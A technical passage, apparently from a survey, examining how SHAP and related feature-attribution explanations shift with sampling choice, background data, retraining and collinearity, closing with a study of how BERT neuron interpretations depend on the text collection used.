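Even after agreeing on a reference group, analysts must choose between marginal and conditional sampling. In an example from Merrick and Taly, a moving company's model recommends every man and no women, and ignores lifting ability. Of the applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. The average recommendation is therefore 0.9, and a man who lifts well gets 1.

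| SHAP value | Marginal sampling | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Being male | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Being a good lifter | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Marginal sampling gives lifting no credit because changing a person's lifting ability never changes the recommendation. Conditional sampling gives it half the credit because every good lifter in the data is a man, so learning that someone lifts well is enough to know that the model will recommend them.

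Marginal sampling measures how the model's output changes when someone swaps in a feature value, while conditional sampling measures how much a feature value helps to predict the output. The comparison group also changes during the conditional calculation. Once lifting is known, the average covers only the good lifters.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional sampling depends on the purpose. They recommend marginal sampling for loans, because an applicant wants to know about the bank's model. To test this, they trained a logistic regression on Lending Club data, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

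This result was almost certain, because in a logistic regression a feature's marginal SHAP value on the log-odds scale is exactly the change from setting that feature to its average. The ranking therefore starts with the features for which this change reduces the risk most. The experiment illustrates what marginal SHAP measures, but it isn't independent evidence that applicants are better off with it.

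Chen and colleagues prefer conditional sampling for scientific discovery. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes because it shared credit with the ones the lasso had ignored.

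Changing the model to an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, worked about as well with marginal SHAP. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

Both sides also appeal to fairness. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without using body mass index (BMI), and conditional SHAP still gave BMI credit because it correlates with features the model did use. They argue that this could help reveal a model that depends indirectly on a sensitive feature. In the hiring example, however, giving credit to correlated features hides half of the model's reliance on sex. Conditional SHAP can therefore suggest that a model uses a proxy, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses a feature directly should use marginal SHAP.

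Marginal sampling has a weakness too, because it can run the model on impossible combinations of values. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) therefore favors marginal sampling for explaining a model and conditional sampling for explaining the wider system, where impossible combinations could cause problems.

### Whether the choice helps users

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues tested eight versions of SHAP on 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. In 3,735 case reviews, the participants saw a model's score, usually with an explanation, and judged whether the case was risky. No version reliably improved their accuracy. Conditional SHAP made them more confident, with the odds of a higher confidence rating 1.58 times as high as with no explanation. With marginal SHAP, the odds were 1.11 times as high, a difference that could easily be chance.

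One of the eight versions compares a case only with reference cases that received a chosen kind of prediction, like comparing a rejected applicant with accepted ones. Participants found it less clear than the average explanation. But they were judging other people's cases, and an applicant who wants to know what to change might find the comparison more useful. This version's values also changed the most when the researchers slightly altered the case.

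## SHAP values recalculated with new background samples

Two analysts can use the same model, applicant, comparison group and sampling method and still get different SHAP values. The software usually draws a random sample from the comparison group, often of 100 rows, and a rerun may draw a different one. Both runs estimate the same quantity, so any difference between their results is sampling noise.

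Small background samples save computing time. With ten features, SHAP can reveal 1,024 different sets of features, so explaining one prediction with 100 background rows requires about 102,000 model runs. With 36,000 rows, it would require about 37 million. Baniecki and colleagues quote a warning from the widely used *shap* package that even 110 rows could be slow, along with a suggestion to use a random sample or cluster centres instead.

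### Rerunning only the explanation

Hwang and colleagues use the term "explanation multiplicity" for the existence of several valid but substantially different explanations of the same decision. The word "valid" fits when one explanation compares a loan applicant with borrowers who repaid and another compares the applicant with borrowers who defaulted, because each correctly answers a different question. It fits less well when only the background sample changes. Both runs then estimate the same answer, so if they disagree about the most important feature, at least one of them is wrong.

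The study covers four datasets and five types of model: decision trees, random forests, gradient-boosted trees, a simple neural network and FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables. Each run uses two random seeds, numbers that fix a program's random choices, with one for training the model and the other for explaining it. Changing only the second seed separates sampling noise from the variation caused by retraining. Sampling noise was generally larger than retraining variation on the two big datasets and smaller on the two small ones.

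For each person in the test set, the researchers ran SHAP five times, each time with a different explanation seed and 100 background rows, then compared all ten pairs of runs. The table shows results for FT-Transformer with Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model.

| | German Credit | Diabetes | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People explained | 198 | 79 | 9,000 |
| Features | 16 | 8 | 10 |
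| Pairs of runs with different leading features | 4.4% | 5.9% | 42.9% |
| People whose leading feature changed at least once in five runs | 8.1% | 11.4% | 67.7% |

Give Me Some Credit is a public dataset for predicting whether a customer will fall seriously behind on payments within two years. When SHAP values for the same prediction were calculated twice with different background samples, the top feature differed in 43% of pairs, the top two in 53%, and the top three in 49%.

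The leading feature kept its rank in about 96 to 97% of runs on German Credit and Diabetes. Longer lists of top features were less stable. On German Credit, the top two features changed in 14% of pairs, the top three in 26% and the top five in 46%, averaged over four ways of choosing the background. A bank that gave applicants five reasons instead of two would therefore be much more likely to give different reasons when the background sample changed.

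### Baselines of different strictness

The random explanations that Hwang and colleagues use as a baseline depend on the measure of distance. For Euclidean distance, they divide a fixed total attribution T among d features at random, do the same again independently, and calculate the expected squared distance between the two results:

E‖X − Y‖² = 2T²/(κ + 1) × [ 1 − ρ²/r − (1 − ρ)²/(d − r) ]

Here r is the number of top features, ρ is their average share of the total, and a higher κ makes the random divisions more alike. The researchers set T to 0.4 and r to a third of the number of features, rounded down. They try values of ρ from 0.6 to 0.8 and of κ from 5 to 15. For ten features, the square root of this formula ranges from about 0.125 to 0.21. They count a pair of runs as above the baseline if the distance between them exceeds the lower end of this range.

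For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, 0% of pairs were above the threshold. This is weak evidence of stability, because the threshold is probably too high for this dataset. Only 6.7% of the customers fell behind on payments, so most predicted risks, and the attributions that explain them, are likely to be small. If the absolute values of a customer's attributions add up to 0.06 in each of two runs, the runs can't be more than 0.12 apart. With only 25 background rows, the rate was still 0% on this dataset, but it reached 32% on a census income dataset for one way of choosing the rows.

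The rank baseline is much easier to exceed. It makes two slightly shuffled copies of one ranking. The shuffling follows the Mallows model, in which each additional pair of features in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by q, with q between 0.3 and 0.5. On German Credit, the lowest expected top-3 Jaccard distance is 0.298. Replacing just one of the top three features already gives a distance of 0.5, so any change in which features are in the top three exceeds the baseline. The 49% for Give Me Some Credit is therefore the share of pairs whose top three features differed.

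With q at 0.3, two randomly shuffled rankings have different top threes about 57% of the time and different leading features about 46% of the time. FT-Transformer's runs on Give Me Some Credit disagreed slightly less often than the shuffled rankings on both measures. The difference between 0% and 49% is partly due to differences in how the two baselines were built, so the raw rates are a better guide to what a customer would experience.

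### Why close attributions swap places

A marginal SHAP value is an average over the reference rows, so it has the usual 95% interval for an average, which *SHAP@k* (2023) applies to sampled SHAP values:

φ ± 1.96 × σ/√n

where σ is the standard deviation of the SHAP values against single rows and n is the number of rows. Two features are hard to rank if the gap between them is small compared with this kind of error.

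Suppose a customer's late payments have a true SHAP value of 0.020 and credit utilization has one of 0.018, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.04 across reference rows. With 100 rows per run, the typical error in the difference is 0.004, twice the gap. Utilization would rank higher in about 31% of runs, and two runs would disagree about the order 43% of the time. The values would typically move by only a few thousandths, so the Euclidean distance between two runs would be small even when the order changed. If the gap were 0.020 instead, the order would almost never change.

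This also explains the results for German Credit, where one feature usually has a clear lead and the rest have nearly equal attributions. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) uses the same fact to save computation, by taking more samples only where the order is still uncertain. In one example, the initial 100 samples were enough to confirm that marital status came first, because its lead was wide.

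Near-ties are more likely when a dataset has many features. Hwang and colleagues also tested a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, where the three top-ranked features differed in 78 to 84% of pairs. Part of that disagreement comes from the software's random choice of which feature sets to evaluate, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of changing the background sample.

### Confident predictions

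A confident prediction can have an unreliable explanation. The ranking of features depends on the gaps between their attributions, and these gaps can be small when a model is confident because many features contribute about equally.

Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (probabilities of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) with uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). The SHAP values of confident predictions varied less between runs, but they were also smaller, so features still swapped places in the ranking. For several types of model on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the rankings differed between runs at least as much for confident predictions as for uncertain ones.

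One German Credit applicant had a predicted probability of 94% of being a bad credit risk. Five runs gave these results:

| Feature | Median SHAP value | Range | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
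| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

No two runs had the same top three features, and no feature was in the top three in more than three runs. Existing credits ranked second in one run and eleventh in another.

This applicant is an extreme case. Rankings from the random model would disagree this much only 0.2% of the time, but they would disagree as much as the median applicant's 68% of the time. For the median applicant, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs. High confidence can still come with an unreliable explanation, but most people in this dataset would get a fairly consistent one.

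### Larger backgrounds

Using more background rows reduces disagreement, but more slowly than the square-root rule might suggest. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, going from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the share of pairs with different top threes from 49% to 19%. Sixteen times as many rows should reduce the typical error to a quarter, but the disagreement fell only by a factor of 2.6. In the invented example, the same increase would reduce it from 43% to about 4%. Many real customers have features whose SHAP values are closer together than in that example, and their top threes need the most rows to become stable.

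In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) explained a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They drew 100 random background samples at each of several sizes and measured how much the SHAP values varied. Increasing the sample size from 100 to 1,000 rows reduced the variance about 14-fold for age and 5-fold for heart rate, compared with the 10-fold reduction expected from simple random sampling.

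If every run uses all the training rows as the background, the background can't cause any disagreement. In that setting, Hwang and colleagues measured disagreement that rounded to zero on Diabetes. On German Credit, the top three features still differed in roughly 9 to 13% of pairs for the two neural networks.

The remaining disagreement arises because the software evaluated only 1,024 of the 65,536 possible sets of German Credit's 16 features. The explanation seed did not fully control which sets were chosen, so these results mix two kinds of noise. This matters much less for Diabetes and Give Me Some Credit, where the software could evaluate every set.

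Conditional sampling did not remove the noise either. On Diabetes, averaged over the two neural networks, 84% of pairs of runs had the same top three features with conditional sampling, compared with 77% with marginal sampling. But the conditional method used all 313 training rows and the marginal method used only 100, so the comparison doesn't show that conditional sampling itself is more stable.

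### Cluster centres

K-Means divides rows into clusters and represents each cluster by its centre. Using 100 centres as the background gives nearly the same SHAP values in every run, because each run summarises the same training data and the seed affects only where the algorithm starts.

However, the average prediction over a cluster can differ from the prediction at its centre. Suppose a model squares its only feature and a cluster contains the values 0, 1 and 2. The average prediction is (0 + 1 + 4)/3, or about 1.67, but the prediction at the centre is 1, and rerunning the calculation would give 1 every time. Centres also discard the combinations of feature values within a cluster, which matters if the model has interactions between features.

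Hwang and colleagues compared each method's SHAP values with those based on all the training rows of the Diabetes and Give Me Some Credit datasets. In many cases, the K-Means values varied less between runs than the random-sampling values but were further from the full-data values. In those cases, an analyst who checked only whether reruns agreed would choose the less accurate method.

The comparison is flawed for the neural networks. The average prediction plus the SHAP values should equal the model's output, but for FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, this sum differed by as much as 0.22 between the sampled and full-data runs. The runs may therefore differ in more than the background data. The sums matched for the tree models, so the comparison is more trustworthy for them.

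Software details can add another error. Kernel SHAP weights each centre by the size of its cluster, but the study's runs with Permutation SHAP, another version of the method, weighted every centre equally. A centre that represented ten customers had as much influence as one that represented a thousand.

### Compressed backgrounds

Baniecki and colleagues propose a better way to choose a small background, which they call "compress then explain". An algorithm called kernel thinning selects real rows so that averages over the selection closely match averages over the full dataset for a wide range of smooth functions. These functions can involve several features at once, so the selection reflects the joint distribution as well as each feature's histogram. A random sample might include too many customers with both low income and high debt, and kernel thinning is designed to avoid such imbalances.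 Reducing 20,000 rows to 128 takes less than a second.

On five datasets, compressed backgrounds reduced the average error of explanations by 20 to 45% compared with random backgrounds of the same size, across SHAP and a related measure of global importance. Error here means the difference from an explanation based on a much larger set of rows. For Kernel SHAP on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the reduction was 39%, and random sampling would need about 2.7 times as many rows to match it. With compression, the errors also varied about half as much between repetitions. Clustering, even with real rows as the centres, often gave larger errors because it did not consistently match the original distribution.

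The improvement in rankings is smaller. Hwang and colleagues included compressed backgrounds in their tests of FT-Transformer and measured how often the leading feature differed between two runs:

| Dataset | Random background | Compressed background |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 32.0% |

Compression helped only on the large dataset, where nearly a third of pairs still disagreed. This fits the error reductions, since a smaller error settles some close rankings but not the closest. The diabetes dataset has only 313 training rows, so there is less to gain from choosing 100 of them carefully. Compression takes little enough computation to be worth using with a large dataset, but it doesn't make the order of near-ties meaningful.

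### Stable global rankings

*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports results that seem to contradict this instability. It ranks features by their average absolute SHAP value over many rows. On seven regression datasets with random forests, rankings from 50 explained rows had average rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00 with rankings from up to 600 rows. The two rankings also shared 92 to 100% of their five highest-ranked features on average, although complete overlap was guaranteed for two of the datasets because they have only four or five usable features.

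This experiment changed which rows were explained, not which rows formed the background. Even with a new background, a global ranking can be stable while many individual rankings are not. Suppose a model uses two features, A and B, and has two kinds of customer:

| | Share of customers | SHAP value of A | SHAP value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 60% | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| Clear lead | 40% | 0.100 | 0.020 |
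| Average | 100% | 0.052 | 0.019 |

If the typical error in the difference between A and B is 0.004, the global gap of 0.033 is about eight times as large, so A almost always ranks first globally. But for customers with a near-tie, two runs would disagree about the order 48% of the time. These disagreements would affect 29% of comparisons across all customers.

Global rankings change when features have similar overall importance. Yuan and colleagues divided their global rankings into quarters and measured how much each quarter's features overlapped between runs. The average Jaccard similarity rose from 0.87 with 100 background rows to 0.92 with 1,000, but the exact order still varied. They concluded that SHAP ranks the most and least important features more reliably than those in the middle. Their measure exaggerates this difference, because a feature can leave a middle quarter by moving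 up or down, but can leave the top or bottom quarter in only one direction.

A stable global ranking also doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. Kim and colleagues designed the φ-table to add this information. They select the features with the highest SHAP importance and use them to fit a linear model to the original model's predictions. The table lists each coefficient with a 95% confidence interval, along with how well the linear model fits and how much the coefficients change when the explained rows are resampled.

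In an example using California house prices, median income ranks first and has a clearly positive coefficient of 0.78. Average occupancy ranks second, but its coefficient is −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.07. The model relies on occupancy, but the data don't support a single direction for its effect.

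## Explanations after retraining on slightly different data

When a bank retrains its model, the new model may rely on different features. The explanation then changes, even if the applicant, the reference data and the model's accuracy stay the same.

### One corrected label

Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past loans, with two nearly duplicate features: the salary on the applicant's payslip and the income on their tax return. It trains a decision tree that uses one feature and one cut-off, and predicts repayment for everyone above the cut-off. The best rule using the payslip gets 100 loans wrong and the best rule using the tax return gets 101 wrong, so the tree uses the payslip.

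The two rules disagree about only 11 applicants. The payslip rule is right about six of them and the tax rule about five. The bank then corrects a wrong label on one of those six loans. The payslip rule now makes 101 errors and the tax rule 100, so the retrained tree uses the tax return.

Both trees are 90% accurate on their training data, and they agree on 989 of the 1,000 applicants. But with marginal sampling, a feature that the model doesn't use has a SHAP value of zero. Because of one label, the payslip gets all the credit in every applicant's first explanation and none in the second.

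Researchers use the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many models are about equally accurate. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

### Networks retrained on noisy data

Meyer and colleagues published one of the first systematic studies of this problem in 2023. They trained neural networks with five layers of 50 units on three datasets. The first was the HELOC data on borrowers, described earlier. The second was the Adult data, which have 32,561 people and six features and are used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The third was the WHO data, which have 2,928 rows and 18 features and are used to predict whether a country's life expectancy is above the global median.

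For HELOC and Adult, the researchers added random noise to every training row and retrained. For WHO, they trained first on the years before 2012 and then on all years. Each retrained network started from the same random weights as the original, which removed one major source of variation. A bank that also changed the random seed would probably see larger differences in the explanations.

The table shows how stable explanations on HELOC were under noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. SmoothGrad averages the input gradients over many slightly altered copies of a case.

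| Method | Cases with the same top five and the same signs | Average share of the top five kept with the same sign | Cases where no top-five feature changed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 1% | 55% | 71% |
| LIME | 7% | 66% | 16% |
| Kernel SHAP | 9% | 70% | 79% |
| SmoothGrad | 90% | 94% | 94% |

The first column reports a strict test, because replacing one feature out of five counts as a failure. Two random top-five lists from HELOC's 23 features would share about one feature, while these explanations typically kept about three. With Kernel SHAP, the features that remained important usually pushed the prediction in the same direction as before. With LIME, at least one of the top features changed direction in 84% of cases.

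Hwang and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP also varies between runs on a fixed model. Retraining may therefore not account for all of its changes. Input gradients have no sampling noise, so their low score comes entirely from the new network.

The results also hold without artificial noise. After retraining with the extra years of WHO data, the top five features and their signs stayed the same in 3% of cases with input gradients, 6% with LIME, 5% with Kernel SHAP and 90% with SmoothGrad.

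Meyer and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad is more stable because it averages over altered copies of a case in a small neighbourhood around it. This stability doesn't make SmoothGrad more accurate, because if the copies are far from the original case, the average describes the network's general trend and may miss what the network does at that case.

### From a change in the data to a change in the explanation

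Meyer and colleagues also derived a limit on how far input gradients can move after retraining. They first limit the change in the network's parameters, θ:

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(L × d / γ) + C

Here d is the matched-pair distance per row between the two training sets, and L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a row moves. Weight decay penalizes large weights by γ times the sum of all the squared weights. C is small if both networks fit their own data about equally well.

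In the proof, moving the rows by an average of d raises the old network's loss by at most L × d. The penalty makes the loss rise by at least γr² at a distance r from the new optimum. Apart from the correction C, the old parameters must therefore be within √(L × d / γ) of the new optimum, because any further away their loss would rise by more than L × d.

The second step turns the change in parameters into a change in gradients:

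average gradient change ≤ G × ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖

G is the average rate at which the gradients change as the parameters move in a straight line from θ₁ to θ₂. For a network with one hidden layer and independent, normally distributed inputs, Meyer and colleagues show that G is at most the size of the weights plus β times a second measure of their size. β is the greatest curvature of the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. The ReLU activation has a sharp corner, so its β is infinite. Softplus is a rounded version of ReLU.

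In the first formula, quadrupling the weight decay halves the main term, while halving the change in the data lowers it by only 29%. Small changes in the data can therefore have disproportionately large effects and still stay within the limit.

The formulas rely on the strong assumptions that training includes weight decay and finds a unique optimum, and that the loss is quadratic near that optimum. Neural networks don't have a unique optimum, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the predictions. The matched-pair distance also ignores labels, so the limit doesn't cover a change like the corrected loan. Meyer and colleagues offer the formulas as a guide to which training choices help, and don't expect them to give tight numerical estimates.

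### Weight decay and smoother activations

An example with two nearly duplicate features shows why weight decay helps. Suppose both features are standardised, their correlation with each other is 0.99, and each has a correlation of 0.80 with the outcome. In a slightly different dataset, the correlations with the outcome are 0.805 and 0.795. A linear model's input gradients are its weights, so the weights in the table are also the model's explanations.

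| | Weights on the old data | Weights on the new data | Variance explained on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.90 and −0.10 | 64.8% |
| Weight decay of 0.05 | 0.38 and 0.38 | 0.43 and 0.34 | 64.3% |

Without weight decay, a tiny change in the data gives one feature nearly all the weight and makes the other's weight negative. If the loss is half the mean squared error, the difference between the weights is

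w₁ − w₂ = (c₁ − c₂) / (1 − ρ + 2γ)

where c₁ and c₂ are the correlations with the outcome and ρ is the correlation between the features. With ρ at 0.99 and no weight decay, the model multiplies any difference between c₁ and c₂ by 100. Weight decay of 0.05 reduces that to about nine, at a cost of half a percentage point of explained variance.

Meyer and colleagues found a similar effect in their networks. On the WHO data, the average change in the gradients after retraining was 0.295 with no weight decay, 0.150 with a weight decay of 0.001 and 0.003 with 0.01. Test accuracy stayed about the same. Some of this reduction may occur only because smaller weights produce smaller gradients, and therefore smaller differences between them. But the overlap between top-five lists on HELOC also increased, and shrinking every gradient equally would not affect that.

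Smoother activations helped less. With softplus, the change in the gradients fell from 0.150 to 0.102 at the milder setting and to 0.076 at the smoother one, although the ranges across trials overlapped. In a related test, the smoother setting lowered test accuracy from 92.9% to 91.8%.

Continuing to train the old network changed its parameters less than retraining from scratch did (1.53 compared with 3.50), but it changed the gradients almost as much (0.122 compared with 0.150). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and longer training of the original network all made explanations less stable.

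### A theorem about feature rankings

Weight decay stabilises the linear model by giving near duplicates similar weights. A ranking still has to put one of them first. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can have all three of these properties when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated:

- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a larger attribution than another, the ranking puts it higher.
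- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The premise is that training can produce two models, such as the two loan trees, that order a pair of features in opposite ways. A complete ranking must put either the payslip or the tax return first. If the ranking is stable and puts the payslip first, it does so for the second tree too. That tree uses only the tax return, so the ranking isn't faithful to it. Putting the tax return first causes the same problem with the first tree.

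The proof also needs the ordinary rule that if a ranking puts one feature above another, it can't also put the second above the first. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in the proof language Lean.

The theorem is correct but modest, since it shows only that one fixed list can't describe two different models. Its importance depends on how often retraining reverses the order of a pair.

### How often the order reverses

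The correlation between two features is not enough to predict their flip rate. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which describe tumour cells. The perimeter and area of the largest cells have a correlation of 0.98, and their flip rate was 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Average area and average concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their flip rate was only 2%. The theorem covers both pairs, because one reversal is enough, but in practice an analyst could trust the order of the second pair.

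The order of two features is stable when one matters clearly more than the other. The next table gives flip rates from simulated data, where the researchers set how strongly each feature affected the outcome.

| Difference between the two effects | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 48% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 48% |

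These thresholds are uncertain. A second experiment in the same paper, also with a correlation of 0.9, produced no reversals at a difference of 0.2, while the table shows 48% for the same difference. The paper doesn't reconcile the two results.

Caraker and colleagues also claim that opposite rankings are inevitable at any positive correlation. Their proof gives each order a probability of one half, which is justified only if the two features are interchangeable in the data. The zeros in the table show that the claim doesn't hold for features with different effects.

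The breast cancer experiment also mixes several causes, because each model had its own random seed and its own split into training and test rows. Of the 435 feature pairs, 162 had a flip rate above 10%. When the researchers fixed the split and changed only the seed, the number fell to 102. So random choices in training account for much of the instability, and the changed rows seem to account for the rest. For neural networks, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that it is still unclear which sources of randomness matter most.

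### Choosing which property to give up

Most people who use SHAP give up stability, knowingly or not, because they explain the model they have, and its ranking of features may change when they retrain it. This is the right choice for explaining a decision that a particular model has already made.

Giving up faithfulness means fixing the order of the features' importance in advance. For interchangeable features, that order would be wrong for half the models. A lender could tell a rejected applicant that income mattered more than existing debt when the model relied more on debt.

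Giving up completeness means allowing ties between features. Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models, averaging their SHAP importances and reporting features as tied if the average difference is too small to be reliable. In their example, a loan rejection notice names income and debt-to-income ratio as joint reasons.

That notice would be stable, but it could still be wrong about the model that made the decision. If the lender's model used only debt-to-income ratio, raising the applicant's income while keeping the ratio the same would not change the decision. An average over many models describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which is more useful to a scientist than to this applicant.

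Averaging can also take more models than expected. For cell perimeter and area, the flip rate was 45% with single models and 30% with averages of 25. The paper reports 0% with averages of 50, but only 50 models existed, so repeated averages may have contained the same models. The paper's formula implies a flip rate of about 14% with 50 models and 5% with about 120.

### Clusters of explanations

Accurate models can also disagree for reasons other than near duplicates. In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) trained 1,000 logistic regressions on each of ten splits of the breast cancer data, varying only the strength of the penalty on large weights. Each model's explanation was a list of the features' average absolute SHAP values. Bensmail then used a clustering algorithm to look for groups of similar explanations.

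It found two clusters in every split, with average accuracies between 96% and 98%. With a fixed penalty, there was only one cluster. Varying the penalty also produced several groups on artificial data whose features were uncorrelated.

The models' predictions for individual patients sometimes differed too. In one split, a representative model from one cluster gave a patient with a malignant tumour a 72% probability of cancer, while a model from the other cluster gave 4%. The two models' predictions differed by more than 10 percentage points for 76 of the roughly 170 test patients. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in their individual predictions as well as in their explanations.

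The evidence for two separate clusters is weaker, because the algorithm can produce them from explanations that vary gradually. Before clustering, the algorithm as described subtracts the average explanation from each explanation and rescales the results to the same length. Suppose four models divide importance between two features as 60:40, 55:45, 45:55 and 40:60. Subtracting the average, 50:50, and rescaling makes the first two explanations identical to each other, and does the same to the last two.

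It is also hard to explain why both clusters contain penalties from almost the whole range. For fixed data and a fixed penalty, this type of logistic regression has only one solution, and nearly equal penalties should give nearly equal solutions. Either something else varied between the runs or the recorded penalties don't match the models. The overlap needs an explanation before it can support Bensmail's claim that there are two distinct ways of reasoning.

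Bensmail's warning about averages holds even without separate clusters. In the example with four models, the average of 50:50 describes none of them.

### Importance scores from resampled data

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, propose keeping the whole spread of a feature's importance across retrained models. In one example, they trained boosted trees to distinguish two types of leukaemia, using three different splits of a dataset with 7,129 gene measurements from only 72 samples. All three models classified their test samples perfectly, but their top three genes differed. A laboratory that followed up one model's top genes could have spent its money on different genes if the data had been split differently.

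Their method draws a bootstrap sample, which is a random sample of the rows with replacement, and trains a new model on it. It then calculates SHAP values for the rows left out and adds up their absolute values for each feature. After many repetitions, each feature gets the score

RoSHAP = (1 − P₀) × m² / s

where P₀ is the share of runs in which the feature's importance is zero, m is the median of its nonzero importances, and s is the standard deviation over all runs. A feature with an importance near 10 in every run and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50. To score well, a feature has to be important and consistently so.

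In a simulation with 600 rows and 1,000 features, only ten features carried signal. RoSHAP ranked eight of them in its top 12 after 1,000 bootstrap runs. A single SHAP run ranked four in its top 12 and gave zero importance to the feature with the strongest signal. Ten bootstrap runs also put eight in the top 12, but the lowest-ranked of the ten features came 317th, compared with 85th after 1,000 runs.

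The simulation doesn't include near-duplicate features, which the score can rank too low. Suppose each model uses either the payslip or the tax return, with equal probability, and the feature it uses has an importance of 10. Each feature then has a P₀ of 0.5, a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, so it scores 0.5 × 100 / 5 = 10. A less important feature with a steady importance of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 36. Income would rank below that feature only because the bank recorded income twice. Grouping near duplicates before calculating the score would avoid this.

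A bootstrap sample is also a fairly large change to the data, since it leaves out about 37% of the rows. Xiang and colleagues therefore measure how explanations vary between fairly different samples, and their method doesn't identify which rows cause the variation.

### Finding the rows that reverse a conclusion

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed a way to find a small set of rows whose removal would reverse a conclusion of a regression or similar analysis, such as the sign of a coefficient. There are far too many combinations of rows to try them all to find the smallest such set.

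Their shortcut has four steps:

1. Give every row a weight of 1, so that removing a row means reducing its weight to 0.
2. Calculate how quickly the result changes as each row's weight changes.
3. Sort the rows by this influence, and add up the largest effects in the chosen direction until the total is enough to reverse the conclusion.
4. Remove those rows and run the analysis again to check.

Suppose 1,000 households gained 1 dollar on average, and one of them gained 1,500 dollars. That household's estimated influence on the average is (1,500 − 1) / 1,000, or about 1.5 dollars. Removing it should therefore change the average from 1 dollar to about −0.5 dollars, and recalculating the average without that household confirms this.

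In a study of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 observations, Broderick and colleagues found one observation whose removal changed the sign of the estimated average effect on household profit. Some of the other conclusions they examined still held after 5% or even 10% of the data was removed. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) uses the same approach to test conclusions about which genes are more active in some cells than in others.

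An estimate with a small standard error can still depend on a small share of the rows. The noise in the estimate, σ, is the standard error multiplied by the square root of the number of rows, n. An effect is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96σ/√n, which shrinks as n grows. If the influences of the rows follow a bell curve, removing the most influential 1% can move the estimate by about 0.027σ, regardless of n. With more than about 5,400 rows, a result can therefore be significant and still depend on 1% of the data.

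Regression weights are especially sensitive to small changes in the data when two features are nearly identical. At a correlation of 0.99, only 2% of each feature's variance is independent of the other feature, which makes σ about seven times as large as it would be for uncorrelated features with the same prediction errors. Removing the most influential 1% of rows can then move the weight about seven times as far.

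The method requires a result that changes smoothly with the row weights. It would work for a logistic regression, but not for the loan tree, which switched from one feature to the other all at once.

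## Language-model components interpreted from one text dataset

The explanations so far describe how a model's output depends on its inputs. Researchers also try to explain the parts inside a language model, usually by running the model on a collection of text and seeing what each part responds to. This text serves as the reference data, so changing it can change the explanation even when the model stays the same.

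### One neuron in three collections of text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and the researchers call each position in the list a neuron. To find out what a neuron stands for, they ran BERT on a collection of sentences, took the ten with the highest values for that neuron and looked for a shared pattern.

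| Collection | Sentences | Top sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | Describe past events and open with a date |
| Online novels | 198,085 | Show a character taking out an object, such as a business card |

Someone who had only the Quora questions would have concluded that neuron 221 detects song titles.

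For the main test, the researchers added 203,736 sentences from across Wikipedia. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not how the researchers had chosen them. Each set contained either the sentences with the highest values for a neuron, the sentences with the highest values for a random direction (a randomly weighted sum of all 768 numbers), or random sentences.

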